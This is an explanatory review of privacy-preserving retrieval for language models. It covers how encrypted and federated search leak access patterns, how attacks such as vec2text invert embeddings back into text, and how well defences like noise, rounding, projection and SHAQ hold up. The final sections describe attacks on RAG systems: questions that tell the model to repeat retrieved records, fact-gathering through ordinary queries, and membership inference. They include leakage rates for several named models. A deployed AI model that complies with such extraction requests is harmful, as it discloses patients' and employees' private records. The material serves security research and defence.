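# Privacy-preserving retrieval for language models: encrypted indices, federated search and differential privacy

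## How does a language model retrieve from private records, and who could see them?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from documents it did not see in training. A search system finds passages relevant to the question, software adds them to the model's prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Patrick Lewis, Ethan Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the technique, with a retriever trained on public trivia and web-search questions. Organisations now use RAG on patient notes, contracts and internal files, often on rented machines. Amazon, Google and Alibaba Cloud all sell services that connect a customer's documents to a language model. Privacy-preserving retrieval is a set of techniques for doing this without exposing the documents, or the questions people ask about them, to parties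 that should not see them.

### One question through a hospital's system

A hospital might use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to let its doctors ask questions about its clinical notes. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divides such a system into three stages: indexing, retrieval and generation.

Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. Software cleans the notes and cuts them into passages. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that passage length is a compromise, because a long passage obscures its main point and a short one can lose the context that gave it meaning. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The hospital stores the embeddings in a database and keeps the passages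 too, because the language model will need to read the text.

Now a doctor types: "Has this patient bled while on warfarin?" The system embeds the question as well. The 2020 design used two neural networks for this, one for documents and one for questions. Write $q$ for the question's vector and $d_1, \dots, d_N$ for the vectors of the $N$ stored passages. The relevance score of passage $i$ is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

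$$s_i = q^\top d_i = \sum_j q_j\, d_{ij}$$

Top-k retrieval returns the $k$ passages with the highest scores:

$$\mathrm{TopK}(q) = \underset{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\},\ |S|=k}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{i \in S} q^\top d_i$$

The 2020 paper gives each passage a probability proportional to $\exp(q^\top d_i)$, which ranks passages in the same order as the inner product $q^\top d_i$ because the exponential is an increasing function. If every vector has length 1, the squared distance between question and passage is $2 - 2\,q^\top d_i$, so the passage with the highest inner product is also the closest to the question.

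The calculation below uses invented two-number embeddings, with the question at $q = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

| Passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted with a nosebleed, taking warfarin | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| Warfarin started for atrial fibrillation | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.168 + 0.768 ≈ 0.94 |
| Gums bled after a tooth extraction | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.576 + 0.224 = 0.80 |
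| Physiotherapy after a knee replacement | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 |

With $k = 2$, the system fetches the two warfarin notes. Many systems first fetch a longer list, then use a second, slower model (a reranker) to reorder it. The software puts the top passages and the doctor's question into one prompt, and the language model uses the notes and what it learned in training to answer.

### How the index finds the nearest vectors

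Scoring every passage takes time proportional to the size of the collection, which becomes impractical with millions of notes. A vector index finds the nearest vectors without comparing all of them, but it sometimes misses one. Many of the systems in this field build on the hierarchical navigable small world graph (HNSW), which *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) proposed.

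HNSW links each vector to some of its near neighbours and arranges the resulting graph in layers. The bottom layer holds every vector, and HNSW picks each vector's top layer at random. Under the usual setting, with about $M$ links per vector, one in $M$ vectors in each layer also appears in the next layer up. For a million vectors and $M = 16$, the second layer holds roughly 62,500 vectors, the third 3,900 and the fourth 240.

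A search starts from a fixed entry point in the top layer. It measures the distance from the question to each neighbour of the current vector, moves to the closest, and repeats until no neighbour is closer than the current vector. Then it drops down a layer and continues from the same vector. The sparse upper layers have long links, so the first few steps cover most of the distance, and steps in the dense bottom layer refine the result. In the bottom layer, the search keeps a list of the best candidates so far. A longer list finds more of the true nearest neighbours but takes more time. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size.

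This walk typically visits tens to hundreds of vectors and fetches tens to hundreds of neighbours for each, according to *Compass*, by Zhu, Patel and colleagues. Each fetch reads from a location in memory or on disk. *Found in Translation* (Jia, Wong and Khandelwal, 2025) points out that the walk ends among the vectors near the question. Someone who can watch which vectors it touches can therefore infer things about the results, and possibly about the question, without decrypting anything.

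### Who sees what

Four parties take part. The corpus owner holds the records (the hospital), the querier asks (the doctor), the host runs the search server (say, a cloud company), and the model provider runs the language model. One organisation can fill several of these roles: a hospital with its own servers and a locally run model fills all but the doctor's. With separate organisations and no special protection, the default looks like this:

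| | Stored text and vectors | Question | Access pattern | Retrieved passages | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus owner | Yes | Only through logs | Only through logs | Owns them, but needs logs to know which ones | Only through logs |
| Querier | No | Yes | No | If the interface shows its sources | Yes |
| Host | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it also runs the chat application |
| Model provider | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

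The access pattern is which stored records each query touches or returns. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is sensitive, using an example with seven encrypted medical records. Suppose five queries return records {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {2,3,4}, {5,6,7} and {4,5,6}. The host can't read any of the records, but it can tell from the overlaps that 1 to 4 belong together, and so do 5 to 7. If it also has some outside knowledge, such as the labels of a few records, it may work out that one group is cardiology and the other dermatology, and then it knows the medical topic of each new query. Replacing the record numbers with meaningless codes doesn't help if each record keeps the same code.

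*MESS* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the "access pattern", which is what a single search reveals, from the "search pattern", which is what the host learns across many searches, above all whether two queries were the same. A host that can recognise a repeated query can count how often it comes up and when, and may be able to guess the query from that.

The table leaves out whoever runs the embedding model, who also receives text. *PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps both documents and questions encrypted on the cloud server, but its protocol names OpenAI's embeddings for turning the question into a vector. If that model runs as an outside service, its operator receives the question unencrypted. After the search, the client decrypts the retrieved passages and sends them unencrypted to the language model. "End-to-end" here therefore means from the client to the search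 server and back.

Bodea and colleagues count five places where data can leak: the source documents, the vector database, the retrieved passages, the answer, and the users' prompts with any logs of them. The vectors protect the text poorly because attackers can reconstruct it from them, and the answers can reveal records to a user who has no access to the server. The review found no mention, in its 72 papers, of protecting the text passages that correspond to the stored vectors, which is strange because those passages are what an embedding attack tries to recover.

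### Why ordinary encryption leaves the data readable

Cloud companies can already encrypt data on disk ("at rest") and on the network ("in transit"), which protects it from someone who steals a disk or intercepts traffic. Neither protects the data from the host during a search. The server has to compute $q^\top d_i$, and it can't do so under standard encryption because the encrypted bits bear no useful arithmetic relation to the original numbers. It therefore decrypts the data first, using a key it can reach, and keeps the vectors and the question readable in memory while it works. Jia and colleagues note that the hypervisor, the software a cloud operator uses to run its customers' virtual machines, ordinarily has unrestricted access to that memory. Cui and colleagues conclude that cloud search services of this kind offer no privacy guarantees.

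Several techniques let the host search over protected vectors without holding the key, but the host still learns something. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Range Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) describes a scheme that stores an HNSW index in protected form. The host in this scheme learns the number of vectors and the length of each, the layers and links of the graph, and the path that each query takes through it.

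Operators also prefer to keep most of the index on disk because it costs less. *Onyx* (Rathee, Watson and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 20 million vectors of 3 KB each need 64 GB of memory, against about 2 GB if most of the index stays on disk. But even when the search itself runs inside protected hardware, the disk usually lies outside it, and the host can log every read. According to *Onyx*, that log can reveal exactly which records a query returned.

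### Who is hiding what from whom

Which of these leaks matters depends on who owns the records and who queries them. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing systems into four arrangements.

When an owner keeps private records on a rented server, the host is the adversary. It should learn neither the records nor the questions, while the querier, who is on the owner's side, may read everything. In Compass, for example, each client stores its own documents and index on a server it doesn't trust. Personal assistants that search a user's messages and browsing history also fit this setting, as do company knowledge bases.

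When users search a public collection, only their questions need protection. Someone looking up symptoms in a public medical library, for example, wants to keep the library's server from learning which page they are looking for. Techniques for this case can leave the documents unencrypted on the server, so on their own they can't help a hospital hide its notes from a cloud company.

*Data split among several servers.* The owner and the querier are different parties, and the owner divides the database among servers so that no single server learns anything unless they collude. Some designs need a majority of the servers to be honest, while others need two servers that never share what they hold. Zhu and colleagues are sceptical of this arrangement because truly independent operators have proved hard to find and an attacker can break into both servers.

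A provider may serve outside users from its own collection, as when a legal publisher sells searches of its archive. The customer wants to hide the question from the publisher, and the publisher wants to hide everything the customer hasn't paid for. These aims conflict at the last step, when the passages are delivered. In the system of Hua and colleagues, the provider has to score 500 to 3,000 candidate passages to get good results, but a customer typically pays for only three to ten per request. Sending all the candidates would give away far more than the customer bought, and letting the customer request specific passages would reveal which ones they chose.

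In a fifth case, several institutions each hold their own collection. Five hospitals, for example, might want to search one another's notes on a rare disease without putting them in a common database. Each hospital then has both records to protect and queries to hide. *Threshold-Protected Searchable Sharing* (2025), which covers search for this kind of collaboration, measures leakage by assuming that an adversary already knows one randomly chosen record, then tracing how much of the index and how much further data the adversary can deduce from it.

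Most designs assume that the adversary is honest-but-curious (or "semi-honest"), meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn all it can from what it sees. Hua and colleagues, for instance, assume a provider that tries to infer what users ask, link their queries and build profiles of them. The assumption reasonably describes a reputable company with a prying administrator, but it doesn't cover a server that returns false results or departs from the protocol to provoke a revealing response. Compass drops the assumption and lets the client detect tampering, though its server can still see when each request arrives and whether it is a search, an insertion or a deletion.

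### Measuring quality and privacy

Protection usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and reports often measure the loss with two scores. One is recall@k, the share of the relevant items that appear among the first $k$ results. In tests of an index, "relevant" means the true $k$ nearest vectors, so a recall@10 of 90% means the search found nine of the ten passages that a full comparison would have found.

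NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) scores how well the first ten results are ranked, using relevance grades that people have usually assigned. With $r_i$ as the grade of the result in position $i$,

$$\mathrm{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{NDCG@10} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG@10}}{\text{DCG@10 of the best possible order}}$$

If only one passage is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.63 when it comes second and 0.29 when it comes tenth. The two measures can disagree. On one collection of 5.4 million documents, Hua and colleagues found that searching a shortlist gave a slightly higher NDCG@10 than searching everything, because the shortlist happened to leave out some high-scoring but irrelevant passages. An index can also have perfect recall and still return bad passages if the embeddings are bad.

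For privacy the standard measure is differential privacy. Take two collections that differ by one record, and pick any group of answers that a randomised procedure might give. Suppose its answer falls in that group with probability $p$ when it runs on one collection and $p'$ when it runs on the other. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, in every such case,

$$p \le e^{\varepsilon}\, p'$$

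Differential privacy limits how well someone who sees the output can tell whether any particular patient's record was in the collection. The limit depends on ε. One record can make an output at most about 11% more likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at ε = 10, where the guarantee is very weak. The ε values of repeated answers add up, so a system that gives ten answers at ε = 0.1 each has a total ε of 1.

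Some papers use ε to describe the privacy of questions rather than records. Hua and colleagues and Cui and colleagues apply an inequality of the same form to two questions whose embeddings are close together, so that the host can hardly tell which one the user asked. Cui and colleagues set the exponent to ε times the number of bits that differ between the two questions' binary codes, so the protection weakens as the questions grow less alike. A small ε of this kind can hide the details of a doctor's question while leaving its general topic visible, and it doesn't guarantee the privacy of any patient's record.

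## How much of a text can be recovered from its embedding?

A hospital that doesn't trust its cloud provider could keep its notes on its own machines and upload only their embeddings. The provider would compare vectors and return the ID of the best match, and the hospital would look up the text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes hosted vector databases that work this way. An attacker with the embeddings can sometimes reconstruct the text, even though a person can't read it from a list of 768 numbers. In the paper's best setting, its attack recovered the exact text of short passages from their embeddings 92% of the time.

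### Why an embedding is not a one-way fingerprint

An attacker trying to recover a text from its embedding can tell whether a guess is close, because embedding models place similar texts close together so that search works. A cryptographic hash, the one-way fingerprint that websites store in place of a password, doesn't reveal this. Like an embedding, it turns a text into a fixed number of digits, but changing one letter of the text changes the hash completely, so a guess that is almost right looks no better than a random one.

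Write $\phi$ for the embedding model and $e$ for a stolen embedding. The attacker wants the text whose own embedding best matches it:

$$\hat{x} = \underset{x}{\arg\max}\ \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1, so it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. An attacker cannot try every possible text. In outline, a language model generates a likely one, the attacker embeds it and compares the result with $e$, and a second model rewrites the text to bring its embedding closer to $e$, after which the cycle repeats.

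An embedding has more than enough capacity to encode a short text. A vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each holds 24,576 bits, while 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 32,000 need at most 480. Two texts could in principle share an embedding, but Morris and colleagues found no evidence that such collisions hindered recovery.

### From loose words to whole sentences

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered between 50% and 70% of a text's words from its embedding, but not their order. They could also identify a text's author, among hundreds, from the embedding without recovering the words. With 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, they did this 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods.

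Recovering individual words reveals less about a text than the percentages suggest. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, point out that "Alice", "likes" and "Bob" don't tell you who likes whom, and they found that the earlier attacks mostly recovered filler words. Their attack, GEIA, was the first to write out whole sentences. It gives the embedding to a GPT-2 language model in place of the first word and trains the model to produce the rest. On casual conversation it scored 53 to 63 out of 100 for word overlap (F1, which penalises both missed and invented words), against 36 to 41 for the better of the two earlier methods. On Wikipedia sentences its lead was only a few points.

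GEIA gets one attempt at each text. The attack of Morris and colleagues, vec2text, adds the cycle of guessing and correcting. Here is how it recovered a sentence about the glass artist Nabo Gass, whose name it had right from the start:

| Guess | Date of birth | Birthplace | Description | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
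| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The third guess lacked only a comma.

On 32-token Wikipedia passages, vec2text's first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction raised exact matches to 41%, and keeping several candidate texts at each round (beam search) raised them to 92%. Most of the improvement comes from comparing each guess's embedding with the target. In a separate test, exact matches plateaued at 4% when vec2text corrected its guesses without re-embedding them, against 52% with re-embedding. The first guess matters little, since vec2text still recovered half the passages exactly when it started from random tokens.

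For a hospital, the most worrying result is that Vec2text can recover names from the embeddings of clinical notes. Morris and colleagues tested it on notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records, in which other researchers had replaced the removed names with fake ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes that contained a name. Vec2text recovered 89% of the full names, though it recovered only 26% of the notes exactly. It did worst on specific medical terms such as "hypoxic", so an inverted note may identify the patient even if the clinical details are wrong.

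Longer passages are harder to recover. With OpenAI's older ada-002 embedding model, vec2text exactly recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens but 8% of those of about 81. On collections whose passages average around 128 tokens, it typically recovered between half and two-thirds of the words. That study didn't include longer passages, although embedding models accept thousands of tokens and many systems store passages of several hundred.

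### Does vec2text hold up?

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) checked the surprising 92% figure and got 94%. It used the original trained models rather than training new ones, so the result confirms the measurement but not the whole procedure.

The attack proved sensitive to text length. A model built for texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 5% of 32-token passages exactly, while the original study had reported 61% with an unreleased model built for 32 tokens. Results on text unlike the training data were also often weaker than first reported. On a biomedical collection, for example, the word-overlap score was 43 instead of 60.

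They then tried passwords from a real leak, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture. With no special training, vec2text recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones from ada-002 embeddings. It recovered none from the embeddings of GTR-base, an open model. A password pasted into an internal document is therefore at some risk even if the host receives only vectors, although these tests embedded each password alone, not inside a longer passage.

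### Attacks that need less access

Training vec2text takes millions of texts paired with their embeddings. Anyone who can query the embedding model can make these pairs from public text, without leaked data. Morris and colleagues estimated that embedding five million passages would cost $35 at 2023 prices. Later attacks need fewer pairs. The table draws mainly on a comparison in *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026).

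| Attack | Must query the victim's embedding model? | What else it needs, besides the stolen vector |
|---|---|---|
| vec2text (2023) | Yes | A large set of text–embedding pairs |
| GEIA (2023) | Yes | Pairs made from texts similar to the victim's |
| TEIA (2024) | No | A small leaked set of pairs |
| ALGEN (2025) | Yes | A small leaked sample |
| ZSInvert (2025) | Yes | Nothing leaked |
| Zero2Text (2026) | Yes | Nothing leaked |

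*ALGEN* (2025) shows that an attacker can partly recover text using only a few leaked samples. The attacker trains a text generator on their own embedding model, then learns how the victim's vectors map to theirs. The recovered text was scored from 0 to 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the original in the same word order. With one leaked sample, the score was about 10. With 1,000 samples, it was about 46 for one open model and above 41 for two of OpenAI's. These scores are far from exact recovery, but the attacker doesn't need a model built for the victim's embeddings.

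ZSInvert uses a trained correction model, but the attacker trains it only once, on their own embedding model. According to *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), it then works on other embedding models, including ones created after the training. Zero2Text needs no advance training. As Raelijohn and colleagues describe it, a ready-made language model proposes sentences, and the attacker learns how to score them during the attack, using the victim's embedding service.

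Keeping the embedding model's identity secret is a weak defence, even though every attack in the table needs either access to the model or leaked pairs. Raelijohn and colleagues could tell which of 13 known models a search system ran by looking only at which documents it returned, on average after a few questions. Their attacker knew the document collection, which is realistic for a public library but much less so for a hospital's notes. An embedding model that outsiders can't query at all is a better barrier, since only TEIA would still be possible.

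### Current commercial embedding models

Most of the results so far come from GTR-base and ada-002, which are now old. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) adapts vec2text to two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and runs GTR-base alongside them. The attacker has some vectors, knows which model made them and can query that model, but cannot see its internals.

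The test used 800 texts in each of five categories, each text 60 to 80 characters long, or about one short sentence. The attack could make up to five corrections and used no beam search. The table gives the percentage of texts the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and whitespace at the ends.

| Category | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
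| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

Many of the inexact reconstructions were close to the original text. BERTScore, which uses a language model to rate how similar two texts are on a scale of 0 to 100, was above 87 for every model on every category of prose. It was 97.9 for health-related instructions embedded with text-embedding-3-small. Training the attack on that model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, and an attacker has to do this only once for all the vectors the model produces.

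The 47.4% comes from health-related requests that people typed to a chatbot, not from medical records. The requests were picked out by keywords such as "symptom" and "vaccine". Many probably follow stock patterns ("What are the symptoms of..."), and a language model can predict much of such a sentence without the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes ran no test without the embedding, so it is unknown how much of the score came from such prediction. They also didn't count recovered names or numbers, and they trained each attack only once. The results don't show that mistral-embed is safer than OpenAI's model in general, since a different attack might reverse the order.

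Other parts of the set-up probably made the scores too low. The attack didn't use beam search, which had more than doubled exact matches in the 2023 study. It was also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens but tested on much shorter texts, a mismatch that reduced one model's performance in the reproducibility study. So the low scores for GTR-base, compared with 92% in 2023, don't mean that its embeddings have become harder to invert.

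### Defences that change what is stored

If the vectors give away the text, the owner can try storing different vectors. Several defences do this, and only one of those below, a differentially private form of random projection, comes with a formal guarantee. The others have only test results behind them, often against a single attack that knew nothing of the defence. (Scrambling the vectors with a secret key is a separate family, which a later section covers.)

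**A secret scaling factor.** The owner multiplies every vector, stored or searched for, by a secret number $c$. The ranking stays the same, but so does the direction of each vector, and the direction is all the attacker needs. Dividing a vector by its own length removes the secret:

$$\frac{c\,e}{\lVert c\,e \rVert} = \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert} \quad (c > 0)$$

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, treat this defence as equal to having none.

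Morris and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\lambda$ to each entry of GTR-base embeddings. They measured search quality over a range of collections and rated vec2text's reconstructions by BLEU, a score out of 100 for runs of words that match the original.

| Noise level λ | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
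| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At $\lambda = 0.01$, the defence stops nearly all of the attack and search loses only 2% of its quality, but there is little room to add more noise. GTR-base vectors have length 1, and noise on 768 entries has a total length of about $\lambda\sqrt{768}$. That is 0.28 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 2.8 at $\lambda = 0.1$, where the noise overwhelms the vector and search stops working.

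The attack in this test had also trained only on clean vectors. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on noisy ones might help it, and that an attacker who can't rebuild the text may still learn the clinical area or the treatment. Random noise can provide a differential privacy guarantee, but this test added far too little for a meaningful one. For two texts whose vectors are a distance of 1 apart, the log-likelihood ratio that ε is meant to cap is typically $1/(2 \times 0.01^2) = 5{,}000$, while even an ε of 10 is a very weak guarantee.

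Seputis and colleagues rounded each number in the embedding to 8 bits, which needs no tuning. On four of five collections, vec2text's BLEU score fell from 39–63 to 16–25, and search quality hardly changed. On the fifth, a set of short questions, the score fell only from 36 to 27. These drops are larger than expected. Entries in a length-1 vector of 768 numbers are typically around 0.04, so 8-bit rounding should change each by well under 0.001, and noise of that size barely hindered the attack in the 2023 study. Seputis and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about the rounding could train a model to account for it.

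In **random projection**, the owner multiplies every vector by a secret random matrix $R$ with fewer rows than the vector has entries. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* uses 100 rows and draws each entry from a normal distribution with variance 1/100. This preserves squared distances on average, with a typical error of about $\sqrt{2/100}$, or 14%, so search still finds roughly the right passages. In the paper's tests, the projection nearly stopped a different kind of attack, in which a user gets the system to reveal private records in its answers. The attacker in those tests never saw a vector, so the results don't show how well the projection protects a stolen index.

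The paper claims no formal guarantee for plain projection. For comparison, it includes a differentially private version that also limits the length of each vector and adds enough noise to satisfy a chosen ε. This version is much less accurate. On one question-answering test, the system gave exactly the right answer 12.5% of the time with no protection, 11.3% with plain projection and 3.6% with the private version at ε = 10. Without any documents, the same language model scored 7.5%.

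**Storing questions in place of documents.** In SHAQ, proposed by Feng and colleagues, a language model writes ten questions or search phrases that a document would answer. The owner uploads their embeddings, in shuffled order, instead of the document's own. When a query's embedding is close to one of these, a separate lookup table links it to the document. Someone who inverts a stored embedding gets a question about the document rather than its text.

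The SHAQ tests used ten collections with 100 queries each, and every document was cut to 32 tokens to suit vec2text. ROUGE-1 measures single-word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages below for unaltered and noisy vectors come from the results for each collection.

| What the host stores | Attacker | Average ROUGE-1 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered vectors | Ordinary | 0.91 | 0.69–0.98 |
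| Vectors with noise of 0.01 | Ordinary | 0.40 | 0.36–0.44 |
| SHAQ | Ordinary | 0.27 | 0.21–0.33 |
| SHAQ | Knows the scheme | 0.34 | 0.21–0.45 |

The ordinary attacker inverts one vector and treats the result as the document. A better-informed attacker tries to gather all ten questions about a document and has a language model reconstruct the original from them. On three of the ten collections, the better-informed attack recovered more from SHAQ than the ordinary attack recovered from noisy vectors. Nobody ran an equally well-informed attack on the noisy vectors, so the comparison between the two defences is incomplete.

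SHAQ also doesn't stop inversion. By the same measure, the generated questions' word overlap with the documents is about 0.28, so an attacker who recovered the questions perfectly would get roughly the ordinary score of 0.27. The harm depends on what the questions reveal. One example in the paper is a question about whether a particular protein reduces tumour burden in multiple myeloma, which is harmless for a research abstract, but a similar question about a patient's note could disclose the diagnosis.

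SHAQ mostly preserved search quality. Compared with unaltered vectors, it changed NDCG@10 by between −0.075 and +0.038 depending on the collection, with an average drop of 0.016. Adding noise instead lowered NDCG@10 by 0.003. An owner who cares less about search could add more noise. On a collection of scientific claims, doubling the noise to 0.02 let an attacker recover less text than SHAQ did (ROUGE-1 of 0.22, against 0.28) but made search worse (NDCG@10 of 0.21, against 0.28). With full-length documents from the same collection, SHAQ raised NDCG@10 from 0.59 to 0.65, but Feng and colleagues couldn't measure how much an attacker would recover in that case because their copy of vec2text only handles 32 tokens. SHAQ also stores ten vectors for every document, and a large language model has to read the whole collection once to write the questions.

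## What can a user draw out through the answers, and do permissions and redaction stop it?

Even if a hospital encrypts its index so well that the cloud host learns nothing, a user could still copy out the records by asking for them, because the language model reads the retrieved passages in plain text and may repeat them. The attacker only needs to be able to ask questions and read the replies, which every user can do.

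A leak doesn't require an attacker. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of someone asking a medical assistant about common side effects of radiation therapy. The search happens to fetch a patient's confidential file, and the answer includes details that identify the patient.

### Copying passages word for word

In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether an attacker could get a retrieval system to copy out its records. They built one system on 200,000 doctor–patient dialogues and another on 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron. Each question retrieved two records. The attacker could only send questions, which combined text to steer the search with an instruction to repeat what it found.

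When asked 250 questions built around random web text, GPT-3.5 copied at least 20 tokens from a record in 115 answers on the medical system and 116 on the email system. Questions aimed at particular diseases drew out copied text more often, in 183 of 250 answers, and gave the attacker 148 dialogues about those diseases. Similarly targeted questions to the email system produced 205 pieces of personal information, such as phone numbers.

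Newer models still have this problem. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, ran six published attacks, with 200 questions each, against several models and four document collections. They scored leakage as a share of the most that 200 questions could extract, so a score of 88% doesn't mean that 88% of the collection leaked. The table gives their results on the Enron emails as percentages.

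| Model | 2024 attack: passages reached | 2024 attack: answers that copied | 2024 attack: leakage | Leakage under the most successful of the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 87.4 | 88.5 | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 87.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 64.4 |

The 2024 attack reached about the same share of passages whichever model wrote the answers, but the models differed in how often they complied with the request to copy. Multiplying the two rates roughly predicts the leakage for this attack (for Gemini, 0.874 × 0.885 ≈ 0.77, against 0.72 observed) and for the others.

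The different attack in the last column got about 65% out of each of Qwen and DeepSeek, which look safe in the earlier columns. An owner who tries one attack on a system and sees almost nothing leak therefore has little evidence that the system would resist others.

*LeakDojo* also found that models that follow instructions better tend to leak more (a correlation of 0.58), which makes sense, since a request to copy text is an instruction. Some ordinary improvements to search also increase leakage. For example, software that rewrites users' questions for clarity helped badly designed attack questions retrieve more passages.

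The newest of these attacks, presented in *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026), recovered up to 96.9% of a whole collection within a fixed number of questions. The attacker knew neither the subject of the documents nor the embedding model, and didn't need a language model to write the questions. The attack needed up to 6.77 times fewer questions than earlier ones to extract half of a collection.

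### Collecting facts through ordinary questions

An attacker can also ask many normal questions instead of asking for copies. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, automated this with software that records the facts it has collected and asks about the gaps. They tested it on 1,000 documents sampled from each of four collections, including medical dialogues and biomedical papers. The attacker knew only the general topic. After 1,000 questions, the search had fetched 66.8% of the documents on average and 84.4% in the worst case.

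These percentages measure how many documents the search fetched, not how much of their text the answers revealed. A document counts even if the answer uses only one fact from it. To test how useful the collected answers were, Yao and colleagues built a rival question-answering service from them. It answered between 38% and 53% of test questions on three of the collections and refused the rest. That makes it a poor copy of the original service, but it is still a lot of information to leak if the documents are private.

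The answering model's safety training made surprisingly little difference. An older attack that asks for copies extracted nothing from GPT-4o-mini, but ordinary questions still reached between 46.5% and 79.9% of the documents. Yao and colleagues also used a language model to check the questions for suspicious intent, and it flagged only 1.07% of them. It probably couldn't have done much better, because each question on its own is one an honest user might ask.

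### Finding out whether a document is there

An attacker who already has a document can use membership inference to test whether it is in the collection. In a clinic's collection of notes on HIV patients, confirming that someone's note is present reveals the diagnosis, even if the system never repeats any of the note.

Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, inferred whether a document was in the collection using about 30 questions per document, at a cost of under two cents. A language model writes specific questions that the document answers and other documents probably don't. If the system keeps answering them correctly, it probably holds the document. The attacker sets the cut-off by running the same test on similar documents known to be outside the collection.

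A commercial detector flagged 5% of this attacker's questions and 12.6% of a set of ordinary questions to a medical chatbot, so a clinic that blocked every flagged question would block patients' questions more often than the attacker's.

When set to wrongly flag 1% of absent documents as present, the attack found about twice as many of the present ones as earlier attacks did. Even that rate can produce many false positives. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people's letters, of which 100 are in the collection, and the attack correctly flags 90 of those. It also wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of the flagged letters aren't in the collection. Someone who checks a single letter, with good reason to suspect that it's there, can be much more confident in a positive result.

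Naseh and colleagues found that the attack fails when the language model can answer the questions without the document. That happens easily when the questions are about general medical knowledge. It should happen less with a patient's note, because the note is the model's only source for what happened to that patient. Private records are therefore probably more exposed than most of the public documents researchers use in these tests.

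### Checking who may read what

The obvious defence is to give the model only passages the user is allowed to read. Search won't do this by itself, because relevance scores don't account for who may see a passage. If a receptionist asks whether a colleague is pregnant, the colleague's own note will rank near the top because it's the best match. The owner has to store a list of permitted readers with each passage and check the user's identity against it.

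Checking after the search is simpler. The index returns its top $k$ passages and software deletes the ones that the user can't see. But there may not be much left. Suppose a doctor may read 5% of the notes, and that permission has nothing to do with relevance. Out of ten results, half a result survives on average, and the chance that nothing survives is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The system would have to fetch about 200 passages to find ten the user is allowed to see. Doctors mostly ask about their own patients, so in practice it should need fewer, but users with narrow access will still often get answers based on very few passages. A message such as "some results are hidden" also reveals that relevant notes exist, which may be all the user wanted to know.

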